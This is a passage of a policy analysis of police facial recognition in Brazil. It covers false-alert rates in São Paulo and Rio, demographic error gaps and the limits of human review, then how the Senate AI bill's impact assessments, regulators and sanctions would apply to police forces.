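A system that raises no alert for 99.9 per cent of people who are not wanted can still produce more than 12 false alerts for each correct one, because almost nobody who walks past is wanted. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The ratio gets worse as the proportion of wanted people falls, so a larger share of the same software's alerts will be correct outside a courthouse than at a school gate.

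The table gives the rate per person scanned. Laboratories usually measure the false match rate per comparison, and one scan against São Paulo's list involves 172,000 comparisons. To keep false alerts at 0.01 per cent of people scanned, the software could make only about six false matches in every ten billion comparisons. A vendor's claim of "99 per cent accuracy" is therefore of no use to a police force unless the vendor explains what it measured.

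Feira de Santana falls between the table's last two rows. If nearly all the fruitless alerts there were false, the false alert rate was about 0.07 per cent per face. The rate could be lower because some of those alerts may have been correct. In central Rio, most fruitless alerts concerned people whom officers never found.

### What "9% to 10%" measures

At a hearing in Rio's state assembly in 2024, Major Agdan Fernandes of the military police said the system's false positive rate was "9% to 10%". He did not say what it was a percentage of, but Brasil de Fato reported it as a share of police stops.

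The 9 per cent figure can't be a share of faces scanned, because in the example above it would mean 90,000 false alerts from a million people, more than any force could respond to. It could be a share of alerts, since 106 alerts in central Rio that year, or 8.1 per cent of the total, identified the wrong person. But those 106 mistakes made up 21.2 per cent of stops. Another 139 people who were stopped had no valid warrant, so almost half of those stopped were either the wrong person or should not have been on the list.

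Even 8.1 per cent is probably too low as a share of alerts, because it counts as correct the 753 of 1,312 alerts in which officers did not find the person and so could not check the match. If the software was wrong in those cases as often as it was about the people officers did stop, there were about 160 more false alerts, and the rate is about 20 per cent.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between cities. In São Paulo, the 59 face errors come to 2.3 per cent of stops, about a ninth of Rio's rate. São Paulo's different software and checks may explain some of the gap. Differences in counting may also contribute, because São Paulo's procedure lets an operator close a case when a patrol finds the wrong person, and the city does not explain whether it counts each of those encounters as a stop.

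According to Rodrigues, the DPU and CESeC found that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil involved a mistaken identification. The rate in central Rio is close to that if outdated warrants count as mistakes, but São Paulo's published figures are far lower. To calculate a national rate, every force would have to count faces scanned, alerts, stops, wrong identities and invalid warrants. An impact assessment would also need these numbers.

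### Differences between groups

The DPU and CESeC also cite research that found error rates ten to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. That range matches a 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested 189 algorithms. The range applied to one-to-one checks, the kind that unlock a phone. In searches of a police photograph database, NIST found more false matches for Black women than for other groups, though some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference. The gap therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. Overall accuracy has improved a great deal in NIST's later tests, but many algorithms still produce more false matches for some groups than for others.

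Differences in false match rates between groups can have a large effect on a street system. If half of the million people in the example have a false match rate of 0.01 per cent and the other half have a rate of 0.1 per cent, the system will produce about 50 false alerts for the first group and about 500 for the second.

Miguel repeats another common figure, an error rate of up to 34.7 per cent for Black women, from research at the MIT Media Lab. It is less relevant because the research tested software that guessed whether a face was male or female, and so did not measure how often a system mistakes one woman for another.

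Ferreira and colleagues report that NTechLab came first in a NIST test on police photographs in 2021 and 19th in 2025, out of about 400 companies. That is a good result, but police photographs are posed and well lit, and an overall ranking does not show how a product performs on each group.

Brazilian data cannot fill the gap. São Paulo has no recorded colour for 592 of the 1,198 people police arrested in the second period, or for 27 of the 36 whom the software misidentified. The other nine entries may also be useless, because the city appears to take colour from the warrant, which in a false match describes the wanted person and not the person the guards stopped. Morando told AFP that the system "has no prejudice", and the city says the courts are responsible for the missing data. Rio's police told the state assembly that they have no figures on race because it is self-declared, though both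 they and São Paulo could ask the people they release.

A watchlist can produce unequal results even if the software is equally accurate for every group. False matches usually occur between people of the same sex and of similar age and ancestry. If a list contains mostly young Black men, most of the false alerts will be for young Black men who pass the cameras.

### Whether human review solves the problem

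Defenders of these systems answer that police do not arrest anyone on an alert alone. In São Paulo, an operator checks every alert against the warrant database, compares the two faces and watches the video before sending a patrol. The officers then look at the person and their documents, and police can check fingerprints at the station. Each stage should remove errors that the previous one missed, so not every false alert need lead to a stop. Most mistakes then mean some lost time and embarrassment for an innocent person. This is a strong argument against judging a system by its raw alerts, and the city's record supports part of it, since police released all 59 misidentified people without formally arresting them.

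The evidence for the earlier stages is weaker. Operators in São Paulo approved all 59 of those matches, but the city does not publish how many false alerts they rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether operators check alerts carefully or approve nearly all of them. Rio's analysts also check images before sending officers. The study's list of outcomes has no category for alerts an analyst rejected, so its 1,312 alerts probably all passed that check. If so, one in five stops involved the wrong person even after human review.

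The software searches a long list for the faces most like the one on camera, so the false alerts an operator sees are the lookalikes that people find hardest to tell apart. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better. The task was harder than comparing two images, but the results suggest that training matters more than having a person in the process.

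Written instructions can also be out of date with the software's settings. São Paulo's operating procedure of 20 May 2025 still set 90 per cent similarity as the threshold for operators to act on a match for a wanted person, three months after the city had raised it to 92 per cent.

Human review is least effective at catching outdated warrants, because the operator checks the warrant in the same database that contains the mistake. Police at the station found the mistake by consulting the court's case file, so the correct information existed before the stop. The city argues that police need to take the person to the station to request a correction to the database. It would be fairer if the courts and the city checked old entries against case files before adding them to the watchlist, starting with child support warrants.

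Human review appears to prevent most wrongful jailings after a facial recognition error, but not wrongful stops. Ferreira and colleagues think an immediate release cancels any violation of rights. It's hard to see how that applies to a man whom police pulled out of a football crowd and searched.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Ferreira and colleagues calculate that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops at catching fugitives. Officers on a visible-policing programme in the same area served 86 warrants in 53,218 ordinary stops, or one for every 618. Police using the cameras served about one for every two stops. But ordinary stops also look for weapons, drugs and stolen goods, and the comparison ignores everyone the cameras scanned. A fairer measure is the total number of warrants served in the area, which was 699 in 2024, against an average of 603 a year from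 2016 to 2019. The cameras accounted for 248 of the 2024 warrants and other methods for only 451, so some of the people the cameras caught would probably have been caught anyway.

Arrests also don't show that crime has gone down. São Paulo's city government points to a drop of nearly 15 per cent in robberies in 2025, but robberies might have fallen without the cameras. The study that Nunes cited to the Chamber's committee found no significant change. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a place that adopts a policy with the change over the same period in similar places that do not. The result doesn't prove that there was no effect, because normal variation in crime figures can hide a small benefit, and the method works only if the places would otherwise have followed similar trends. The study is still better evidence than the city's before-and-after figure.

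The network has grown since then, so a new study would be worthwhile. All 32 of São Paulo's administrative districts now have cameras, so researchers can no longer compare districts with and without them. But coverage is uneven, with 11,037 cameras in the west zone and 3,120 in the north in late 2025. If the city published when each camera began scanning faces, researchers could test whether robberies fell faster where scanning began earlier.

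## The algorithmic impact assessment, step by step

Under the Senate text, a police force would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it put a high-risk system into use. It would have to study the harm that errors like those in São Paulo and Rio could do and record the results. Article 4 defines the assessment as an analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights, with measures to prevent, reduce or reverse the harm and to increase the benefits. Articles 25 to 28 set out the procedure but leave much of the detail to regulators.

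### Who writes it, and when

Article 25 makes the developer or deployer that introduces a high-risk system or puts it on the market responsible for the assessment, according to each one's role in the supply chain. It does not specify how they should divide the work. The company that built a face-matching program knows how it trained the software and how the software performed in tests, but only the police force knows where the cameras are, whom it will search for and what officers will do with a match. Each may ask the other for information, subject to trade secret protection.

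*Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, an amendment Senator Oliveira of Sergipe filed in June 2024, would have required only suppliers and developers to carry out the assessment. That would have saved deployers money, but a company that had never worked in a city could have written the only assessment of its cameras there. The Senate kept the requirement for deployers as well as for suppliers and developers.

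A police force that buys a finished product could still argue that only the vendor put it on the market, but that argument is weak. The bill's definition of that phrase includes first making a system available to its users, which a force does when it gives detectives new software. For biometric identification there is no doubt, because Article 23 requires public bodies to complete an assessment before use.

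Article 26 makes the assessment a continuous process. Whoever wrote it must update it periodically, and at least whenever the system changes significantly. The ANPD would set the general frequency of updates, and the sectoral authorities could set their own.

### What it must contain, and who sees it

The bill requires an assessment to cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The ANPD would add general criteria, following guidelines from a council of regulators that the bill calls CRIA. Until it did, a police force could comply with an assessment of only a few pages.

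Pacheco's 2023 bill was much more detailed, setting out four stages and nine items to record and requiring the assessors to have functional independence. In his final report, Gomes said he had partly accepted ten amendments to remove excessive requirements from the assessment.

The Senate kept the rule that an assessment must cover benefits as well as risks. CIPL, a data policy think tank funded largely by companies, had supported this rule in the earlier draft (CIPL, 2024). Police should be able to show what a system achieves, but they need evidence for each benefit they claim.

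The ANPD and the sectoral authorities would decide when an assessment needs public participation and when a simplified form is enough. The bill defines an affected person as anyone on whom a system has a direct or indirect impact. *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, an amendment by Senator Amin of Santa Catarina, would have limited the term to people who suffer serious harm as a direct result. That definition would have excluded almost everyone whose face a camera scans, and an assessor can't know before a system starts who will suffer serious harm. The Senate text keeps the broader definition.

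The bill requires developers, but not deployers, to send their assessments to the sectoral authority. A police force that buys a ready-made system could therefore wait to share its assessment until a regulator asked for it, and the bill names no sectoral authority for the police. If a developer or deployer later learns of an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the authority, the others in the supply chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

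Article 28 makes the assessment's conclusions public, subject to trade secrecy, and Article 44 creates a public database for these documents. "Conclusions" could mean a full summary of the tests or a one-paragraph statement that the risks are acceptable.

### The extra duties on public bodies

Article 23 adds duties for public bodies that develop or use high-risk systems. They must:

- record who used the system, in which specific case and for what purpose;
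- give people easy access to a human explanation and review of decisions that significantly affect them;
- publish their preliminary assessments;
- stop using a system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the impact assessment identified.

The access log would address a known problem. CGI.br cites abuses of Córtex, a Justice Ministry surveillance programme, and a 2024 report by the news agency Agência Pública that 55,000 agents could use it to follow targets without giving a reason.

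The right to an explanation is weaker in the Senate text than in the original bill. AGORA's copy of the 2023 text gives the responsible body 15 days to answer, with one possible 15-day extension. The Senate text requires an answer within a reasonable time and lets the ANPD set deadlines.

Article 22 requires public bodies to secure access to their databases and full portability of the data when they buy a high-risk system. This makes the duty to stop more realistic, because a city can take its data with it if it leaves a vendor whose product fails.

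The duties in Article 23 also apply to companies that run public services, such as a private metro operator. Public bodies would have a "reasonable" period, set by the ANPD, to bring into compliance any high-risk systems they already use when the law is published. That transition would matter because CGI.br, citing O Panóptico, reports 495 active facial recognition projects in public security in December 2025.

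### The Brazilian and European assessments compared

A police force may also have to write a data protection impact report under the LGPD. Article 27 of the Senate text lets an organisation carry out both assessments together. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) discussed several points where the original bill interacted with the LGPD.

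Article 27 of the EU AI Act also requires an impact assessment. Certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

| | Algorithmic impact assessment (Senate text) | Data protection impact report (LGPD) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-risk system or use; biometric identification by a public body | Mainly a request or order from the ANPD | First use of most high-risk systems by public bodies and private providers of public services; also credit scoring and life and health insurance |
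| Author | Developer or deployer, according to its role | The controller, meaning the body that decides how to use the data | The deployer, which may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's |
| Content | Risks and benefits to fundamental rights, measures to reduce the risks, and their effectiveness | Types of data, methods of collection and security, and analysis of the safeguards | Process, period and frequency of use, people affected, specific harms, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs |
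| Sent to the regulator | By the developer | When the ANPD asks | Results go to the market surveillance authority, with a narrow exception for urgent cases |
| Publication | Conclusions, subject to trade secrets | No general duty, but the ANPD may ask public bodies to publish | Public bodies register a summary in an EU database |
| Police exemptions | None expressly for the police | The general rules exclude most police work, but the ANPD must still request reports | Police must write one, but their database entry is not public and omits the summary |

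The LGPD report is a poor substitute for the other two. It follows personal data through a system, so it should reveal an outdated warrant database or a vendor that keeps images for too long, but it is less likely to cover what happens when an officer trusts a wrong match. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) notes that the ANPD recommends writing the report before the processing starts, but a police force need not follow that recommendation.

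The EU law is more specific about what an assessment must contain. It requires deployers to state how long and how often they will use a system, which would be valuable in Brazil, where many street cameras run permanently. Brazil's bill is better on publication because it has no separate secret register for the police. The bill also includes an express duty to stop, which Article 27 of the EU Act lacks, although EU data protection rules require police to consult the data protection authority if a high risk would remain.

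### A worked assessment: searching a city's camera archive

A hypothetical city of 600,000 people has 500 street cameras and keeps its recordings for 30 days. The state's civil police want software that uses a photograph of a suspect to find every recording in which that face appears. The Senate text defines a deployer broadly enough to include a body that supports a system by supplying data, so the city and the police should write the assessment together.

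The city first defines what the system will be used for. The Senate text doesn't say how serious a crime must be to justify an after-the-fact search, so the city limits these searches to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years and to missing people. It rules out using the system to identify people at a demonstration. It also goes through last year's robbery files and counts the cases in which detectives had a usable photograph but could not trace the suspect by watching the recordings themselves. If there were only three such cases, the city has little reason to buy the software.

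The city next decides which recordings the software will process. Converting every face into a string of numbers as the cameras record it would make searches fast, but it would also give the city a biometric file on nearly everyone who goes outdoors. The city instead chooses to process only the recordings that a detective selects for a case, which is slower but far less intrusive.

The next step is to estimate errors. If each camera records 1,000 faces a day, the archive holds 15 million. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of the whole archive would return about 15 false results. If the suspect appears 12 times and the software finds nine of those appearances, 15 of the 24 results are wrong. A search limited to ten cameras near the crime scene for two hours might cover only 1,250 faces, and would produce about one false result in every 800 searches. Limiting the time and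 place therefore prevents far more errors than a modest improvement in the software.

False results also tend to cluster. A man who resembles the suspect may pass the same camera every morning on his way to work and account for most of the 15 false results. His commute would look to a detective like the suspect's daily routine.

The city should test the software on its own cameras rather than rely on the vendor's error rate, because its cameras have different angles and lighting. It asks 200 volunteers to walk past the cameras at recorded times, then searches for them to see how often the software misses them. To measure false matches, it searches for the same volunteers among 100,000 faces recorded in a week when they were all out of town. Those 20 million comparisons should produce about 20 false matches. If the volunteers belong to four groups of 50, each group would have only about five,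 too few for a reliable comparison. With a million recorded faces, each group would have about 50, but the city would also process many more faces of people who never agreed to the test, so it deletes the data as soon as it has the results.

Everyone in the recordings is affected, but some people face more risk than others. Bus passengers, street vendors and homeless people pass the cameras most often. Some cameras show who visits a clinic, a church or a trade union office. Black residents could face more false matches if the software is less accurate for them, or if police search more often for Black suspects. The city sends a draft to the public defenders and residents' groups, and publishes its replies to their comments.

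The city and the police then agree on safeguards:

- Each search needs a case number and a list of cameras and hours.
- Two trained examiners compare the faces separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
- Police treat a match as a lead and need other evidence before they arrest anyone.
- The case file records the search and the candidates that the examiners rejected, so that the defence can challenge the result.
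- An auditor from outside the unit checks a sample of searches every month.

Before testing, the city also decides which results would make it reject the system. Suppose the examiners wrongly confirm one in 20 of the false results they see. For searches of the whole archive, that means 0.75 wrong leads per search, or about 225 a year if police make 300 searches. If better training and a higher threshold do not reduce this substantially, Article 23 requires the city to give up whole-archive searches. The article's wording covers discontinuing use, but a city that already knows it would have to discontinue these searches should not introduce them. On the same assumptions, limited searches produce almost no wrong leads, so the city approves them and configures the software to block wider ones.

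The city would have to reopen the assessment if:

- the vendor replaced the matching software or the police changed the threshold;
- the city added many cameras or kept recordings for longer;
- the police wanted live searches or a new category of crime;
- audits found more errors than the tests had predicted, or more errors for one group;
- police stopped or arrested the wrong person because of a match.

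A wrongful arrest would probably also trigger the duty to notify the authority immediately. The bill sets no fixed interval for routine reviews, so the city commits to one a year.

### How an assessment can go wrong

A city can write its assessment too late to influence the decision. Articles 23 and 25 require the assessment before a system is put into use or on the market, but not before the tender. A city could therefore sign a five-year contract and install the cameras before studying the risks. Rejecting the system would then mean paying for something it cannot use. The city should finish a first version of the assessment before it publishes the tender, and make the contract conditional on the tests.

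Paraná's attempt to sell Celepar shows the problem, although it concerns a company and not an AI system. The state sent the ANPD its impact reports only after passing the law that authorised the sale. It is much harder to tell when a report on police cameras is missing, because no federal law requires a force to publish its report or to say that it has none.

The Senate text also allows the supplier to write the assessment, since the duty can fall on the developer and the final version dropped the 2023 requirement of independence. A supplier knows its software best, but it has an interest in a favourable result and can't describe how a particular police station will handle a match. A city should use the supplier's tests as evidence and write its own conclusions.

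Secrecy can make a good assessment useless to the public. Article 28 protects trade secrets and does not mention police secrecy, but the Access to Information Law, which Article 44 expressly refers to, lets public bodies classify information that could compromise intelligence work or ongoing investigations. A police force could reasonably use that law to withhold the names on a watchlist or the location of a hidden camera, but it would have a poor case for withholding test results or the number of wrongful stops.

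The duty to stop applies only to risks "identified in" the assessment, so a serious risk left out of the assessment does not trigger it. The force that wants the system also judges whether it has reduced the risks enough. However, the force may not continue merely because the benefits outweigh the harm. If a system leads to many wrongful stops and the force cannot reduce them, the number of fugitives the system catches does not matter under Article 23. A regulator or a court could enforce the duty, but neither would see the problem without access to the full assessment.

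### The live systems outside both classes

Read literally, the bill puts live facial recognition under the four exceptions in neither risk class. If a court accepted that reading, most of the procedure would not apply. The developer would not have to assess the system, and people stopped after a match would not have the bill's specific rights to an explanation, a challenge or human review. The police force would still have to respect the general rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, and have an official review each match.

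On the better reading of Article 23, the force would probably still have to write an impact assessment. But Article 26, which requires updates to the assessment, and Article 44, which requires its inclusion in the public database, refer only to high-risk systems. A city might then assess its live cameras once and never update the assessment, even if its watchlist doubled. Article 28 should still require the city to publish the conclusions, because that article covers impact assessments in general.

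A court could avoid this result even if the bill isn't amended. Article 23 also requires biometric identification to follow "the governance measures" in the law, and the court could interpret those words as including updates, documentation and testing. CGI.br sees a real risk that these systems will escape the main duties. It would delete the four exceptions and let a regulator create new ones only after a public hearing and a risk assessment, with specific legislation to govern them. Adding the permitted live uses to the high-risk list would be simpler.

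CGI.br also points out that cameras must already be scanning to detect a crime in progress. This is a strong reason to assess a network's permanent operation as well as each search. The argument does not apply to every exception, because police can switch cameras on after a judge authorises a search for a known suspect.

### Proposed repairs, and the objections

Data Privacy Brasil wants the law itself to set a minimum method for the assessment, covering preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. It argues that otherwise companies and public bodies will produce inconsistent assessments, even in good faith, and enforcement will be delayed until each sectoral authority writes its own rules. Its proposal would require the ANPD to issue general rules first. This would help most in policing, which may never have a sectoral regulator.

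The draft largely restores the list from the 2023 bill but omits the severity of possible harm, apparently by accident, since the lettering jumps from (c) to (e). It also adds a simplified procedure without specifying who may use it.

The organisation's other proposals include:

- compulsory public participation, which the ANPD could waive or simplify under criteria fixed in advance;
- publication of the whole assessment, apart from trade secrets;
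- an independent opinion on the risk of discrimination before any AI system enters police use;
- a national public register of police AI systems, with their suppliers, legal basis and past incidents;
- regular access to data and automated decisions for public defenders and prosecutors, and an annual report to Congress.

The main objection to the assessment is its cost. CGI.br acknowledges that risk-based regulation moves some of the regulator's costs to the organisations it regulates, and recommends simpler duties for smaller companies. Data Privacy Brasil replies that a compulsory preliminary assessment saves money, because a company learns early whether it needs the full assessment.

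The objection is partly right for small towns. A city as large as São Paulo can easily afford an assessment, but for a town with one camera at its bus station, the assessment might cost more than the equipment. The Chamber could let towns share the common parts, such as tests of the same software, and write only the local parts. Data Privacy Brasil's independent opinion would also be excessive for some tools, such as a program that transcribes interviews, because it covers all AI in public security. Limiting it to biometric and high-risk systems would remove much of the cost.

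Companies also worry about revealing how their products work. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed making the rights of affected people subject to trade secrets, technical feasibility and usefulness, among other criteria. Gomes rejected this because he considered the text already balanced. Trade secrets can justify withholding source code or details of how a company trained its model, but a city can publish how often the software failed in the city's own tests without revealing either. Data Privacy Brasil's proposals do not specify what the police may keep secret. If the law limited secrecy to watchlist names, covert camera locations and open investigations, it would be harder for a force to withhold everything else.

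## Who would enforce the rules, and with what means

The Senate text gives most of the enforcement work to a network of federal regulators, none of which specialises in policing. They would need to detect violations, such as a police force skipping its impact assessment or scanning crowds for a reason outside the four exceptions, and have the power to act on them.

### The network of regulators

The ANPD would coordinate the SIA, the national system for regulating AI. The other members would be a council in which the regulators cooperate (CRIA), a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA), and the sectoral authorities, such as Anatel for telecommunications and Anvisa for health products. A government decree would name the participating bodies.

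Each sectoral authority would write specific rules, carry out inspections and impose penalties within its existing legal remit. The ANPD would write general rules on matters such as impact assessments and reporting serious incidents, and would receive anonymous complaints. Article 47 also makes it the "residual regulator", with full power over economic activities that have no regulator. Software that ranks job applicants would therefore probably fall to the ANPD.

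The ANPD (2024) had proposed itself as coordinator while the bill was in the Senate, arguing that AI needs central coordination because it spans sectors. Business confederations also wanted seats in the SIA, but Gomes refused because the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups.

The most common complaint about this design is that regulators' powers overlap. A bank's credit-scoring software could fall under both the Central Bank and the ANPD, and Data Privacy Brasil expects conflicting rules. It wants sectoral authorities to regulate only within limits set by the ANPD, which would also have priority in opening inspections and could revise a sector's risk classifications. *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (Palma, 2025), a legal opinion by a law professor, proposes a shared rule-making agenda, joint decisions and a way to settle disputes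 between regulators. It also argues that the ANPD's residual role is lawful.

### The gap over the police

Police forces, by contrast, have too few regulators. The ANPD's residual power under Article 47 covers "economic activities", and policing is not one. On a literal reading, no member of the SIA, including the ANPD, would have full power over the police. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the residual power, but Gomes kept it, explaining that it fills a gap for economic activities without a regulator. His explanation supports the literal reading.

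The ANPD would still have powers that do not depend on economic activity. Under Article 49, it could require a description of the data and how they are processed from any public body that uses AI, and could then issue a technical opinion. It could order audits of high-risk systems and of other systems that produce significant legal effects. The latter category should include live facial recognition even if a court put it outside the high-risk class, because a match can lead to an arrest. The ANPD could also accredit outside institutions to obtain data for audits and research.

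The duty to report serious incidents has a similar gap. Article 42 of Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024 required developers and deployers to report these incidents to the sectoral authority, but only after that authority had set the deadline and the criteria for seriousness. If no sectoral authority covers the police, the duty may never take effect.

The government could try to solve this by naming the Justice Ministry as the sectoral authority for policing. The ministry knows the subject, but it oversees the federal forces, helps pay for state and city equipment, and runs the Safe Stadium project, so it would be supervising systems it had promoted. It also has no general power to regulate the states' police, which is why its 2025 ordinance reaches them only through federal funding.

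Removing the word "economic" from Article 47 would be simpler. Data Privacy Brasil's redraft leaves the article unchanged, but would let the ANPD make the final administrative ruling on its own powers and on cases the law does not cover. The ANPD could use that power to claim authority over the police, though a police force would certainly contest it.

### Six sanctions, and which ones reach a city

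Article 50 lists the sanctions. The table follows Gomes's draft, which the committee approved with a few changes two days later.

| Sanction | Effect on a city or state police force |
|---|---|
| Warning | Applies, but costs nothing |
| Fine of up to R$50 million per infraction | Applies on a plain reading |
| Publication of the infraction | Applies once the regulator has confirmed it |
| Ban from regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) for up to five years | Rarely matters |
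| Partial or total suspension of the system, temporary or permanent | Applies, and is the most useful |
| Ban on processing certain databases | Applies, and could cover a watchlist |

Fining public bodies would be a change from the LGPD, under which the ANPD can warn them or suspend their data processing but cannot fine them. The draft's list of sanctions has no such exemption, and the bill's definition of a deployer includes public bodies. For private companies, the draft adds a ceiling of 2 per cent of the group's revenue in Brazil, but the wording is so garbled that it is unclear how this fits with the R$50 million limit. Only the R$50 million limit makes sense for a city, which has no comparable revenue.

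Anyone who uses an excessive-risk system would receive at least a fine, and a legal entity would also face the suspension of its activities. A municipality is a legal entity, but closing a city hall over its cameras would be unreasonable, so a regulator should read this penalty as suspending the system.

Where a system might cause harm that is hard to repair, the draft also lets the competent authority, meaning the ANPD, take preventive measures before reaching a decision and back them with a fine. An amendment by Mecias de Jesus, published by the Senado Federal, would have given this power to the sectoral authority and stopped regulators from adding a second penalty for the same act. Gomes rejected it. The police have no sectoral authority, so under the amendment no regulator would have held this power over them.

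### The constitutional objection and the government's bill

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the President may propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies. The Supreme Court applies the same rule to laws that give those bodies new duties, and has held that a law that breaks the rule is invalid even if the President signs it. Senator Pacheco proposed the AI bill, which gives the ANPD a long list of duties. A company that the ANPD fined could ask a court to annul the fine on the ground that Congress had never validly given the ANPD that power.

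The objection is strong because the AI bill changes the ANPD's duties. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld a Rio de Janeiro city law, proposed by councillors, that required security cameras in schools. The court reasoned that legislators may impose costs on the executive if they do not change the structure or duties of its bodies.

The Senate seems to have noticed the problem. Gomes's draft established the SIA directly, while Article 45 of the Senate text only "authorises" the executive to establish it. This change helps little, because the Chamber's constitution committee has long treated bills that authorise the executive to do something within its exclusive power as unconstitutional if a deputy or senator proposed them. The articles after Article 45 also still assign duties to the ANPD by law. Gomes's April 2024 version was safer because it left the executive to choose the SIA's coordinator.

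Lula's government responded with its own bill, PL 6237/2025, sent to Congress with Message 1,845 of 8 December 2025. The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers' (IAB Nacional) *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) describes the bill as regulating the governance structure in PL 2338/2023. The bill would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*, the council would sit in the SIA with the ANPD, two new committees of experts and civil society representatives, and other public bodies.

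The ANPD would still write general rules and act as residual regulator, as CGI.br's *Nota Técnica PL 6237 Governança IA* points out, but it would no longer be the system's highest authority. This could matter for policing because, if ministers controlled the council, the government that runs the Federal Police would also have authority over the body that checks the force's software.

The Chamber has not voted on PL 6237/2025. Its rules exempt bills from the President from shelving, so this one should also carry over into the next legislature. Ribeiro could copy the bill's provisions into his report on the AI bill, which would give them a presidential origin, although a litigant might still challenge this method. Passing PL 6237/2025 as a separate law would carry less legal risk but take longer.

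If Congress did not fix the governance articles and a court struck them down, the bans in Article 13 could survive, because their validity does not depend on who proposed them. Judges could still enforce the bans against the police without a regulator.

### What the ANPD has to work with

The ANPD started work in 2020 as a small office attached to the presidency and borrowed most of its staff from other public bodies. A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency, and Congress later confirmed the change. The measure also created a specialist career with 200 posts. The agency has to fill these through public examinations, and recruits will have to learn the job before they can carry out inspections.

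Much of the ANPD's new capacity is already committed to enforcing Law 15.211, which protects children online and which Lula signed on the same day as the measure. The law has applied since March 2026 to social networks, games, app stores and other services that children are likely to use. About 90 per cent of Brazilians aged 9 to 17 use the internet, according to figures cited by CGI.br, so the law covers a large share of the digital economy.

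Supervising police AI alone would be a large job, starting with the 495 facial recognition projects in O Panóptico's December 2025 count. If the ANPD filled all 200 posts, it might assign 20 people to police AI. If a serious audit took one specialist three months, that team could complete 80 audits a year and would need more than six years to audit each project once. This estimate excludes phone-analysis tools, crime maps and new projects. The rest of the ANPD would have to write the general rules, run the database of high-risk systems and supervise every industry that has no regulator of its own.

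The ANPD's record of sanctions is modest. Its first, in 2023, was a fine of R$14,400 against Telekall, a small company that had offered voters' WhatsApp contacts to election campaigns. It later sanctioned public bodies, giving warnings to São Paulo's health institute for state employees, Santa Catarina's health department and the Federal District's education department, and ordering the national social security institute to publicise its own infraction. None of these early cases concerned a police force.

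Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has acted faster against technology companies than on police data. In July 2024 it suspended Meta's use of personal data to train AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day Meta disobeyed, and lifted the suspension the next month after Meta agreed to changes. In January 2025 it stopped Tools for Humanity, which scans irises to verify that people are human, from paying Brazilians for their scans. These cases show that a small regulator can stop a large biometric project by preventive order. The ANPD's legal position is weaker on police data, and there it has so far relied mainly on recommendations and requests, as in the Safe Stadium and Paraná cases.

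### Prosecutors, defenders, auditors and judges

Public prosecutors could enforce the rules alongside the ANPD. The Constitution gives them external control of the police, and in 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that this extends to municipal guards, such as the force that runs Smart Sampa. Prosecutors can demand documents, open an inquiry and file a public civil action, a lawsuit on behalf of the public that can lead to a court order binding a whole city. But they depend on the police for their criminal cases, so some may be reluctant to challenge a system that leads to arrests.

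Public defenders can file the same kind of lawsuit and have more reason to, because they represent many of the people whom police arrest. But they often struggle to get basic information. In 2020 defenders and civil society groups went to court to make São Paulo's state metro company hand over documents about its planned facial recognition system, and in 2022 they sued over the system itself.

Audit courts review public contracts and can halt a tender. They mostly look at cost and procedure, but a missing risk study is a procedural failure they can find, as Paraná's audit court showed in the Celepar sale.

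Judges decide whether the rules have any effect. In 2018, ViaQuatro, the private operator of the São Paulo metro's Yellow Line, installed platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. Software estimated the sex, age and emotional reactions of people in front of the screens. Idec, a consumer organisation, sued in August 2018, and within weeks a judge ordered ViaQuatro to switch the cameras off. ViaQuatro argued that the software detected faces without identifying anyone. The trial court ruled against the company in May 2021 and awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, which the state appeals court raised to R$500,000 in May 2023.

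The lawsuit took almost five years to reach that judgment, but the early injunction had already protected passengers. The award was small for a company that runs a metro line. A case against the police would be harder, because ViaQuatro was using its passengers' faces for advertising and could not appeal to public safety.

São Paulo's courts treated Smart Sampa differently. A judge suspended the tender in May 2023 over privacy and discrimination risks, but the appeals court lifted the suspension within days, and the city signed the contract that August. Two cases are too few to show how courts will rule in general, but they suggest that an injunction against a police system is harder to keep than one against an advertiser.

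### One breach, traced from start to finish

Suppose Brazil has enacted the Senate's version of the AI bill, and a city adds 300 former prisoners with no open warrants to the watchlist for its live street cameras. The city wants to know when they enter the shopping district, but no exception in Article 13 allows this use.

Nobody outside the city would automatically learn of the system. The Senate text does not require a force to notify a regulator of a live system or of the categories on its watchlist, and the 300 people on the list would not know they were on it. A guard might complain anonymously to the ANPD, or a public defender might notice that a client's arrest record mentions an alert but no warrant. A journalist could request the watchlist categories under the Access to Information Law, but the city might refuse on security grounds. Enforcement is most likely to fail at this stage,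 because the later powers are useless if nobody finds out about the system.

If a complaint reached the ANPD, it could ask the city for details and order an audit. Once it had evidence, it could try to suspend the system as a preventive measure. The city would argue that policing is not an economic activity, and might add that Congress gave the ANPD its powers unconstitutionally. Either argument could delay the order in court for months. The agency could avoid the dispute by passing its findings to a prosecutor.

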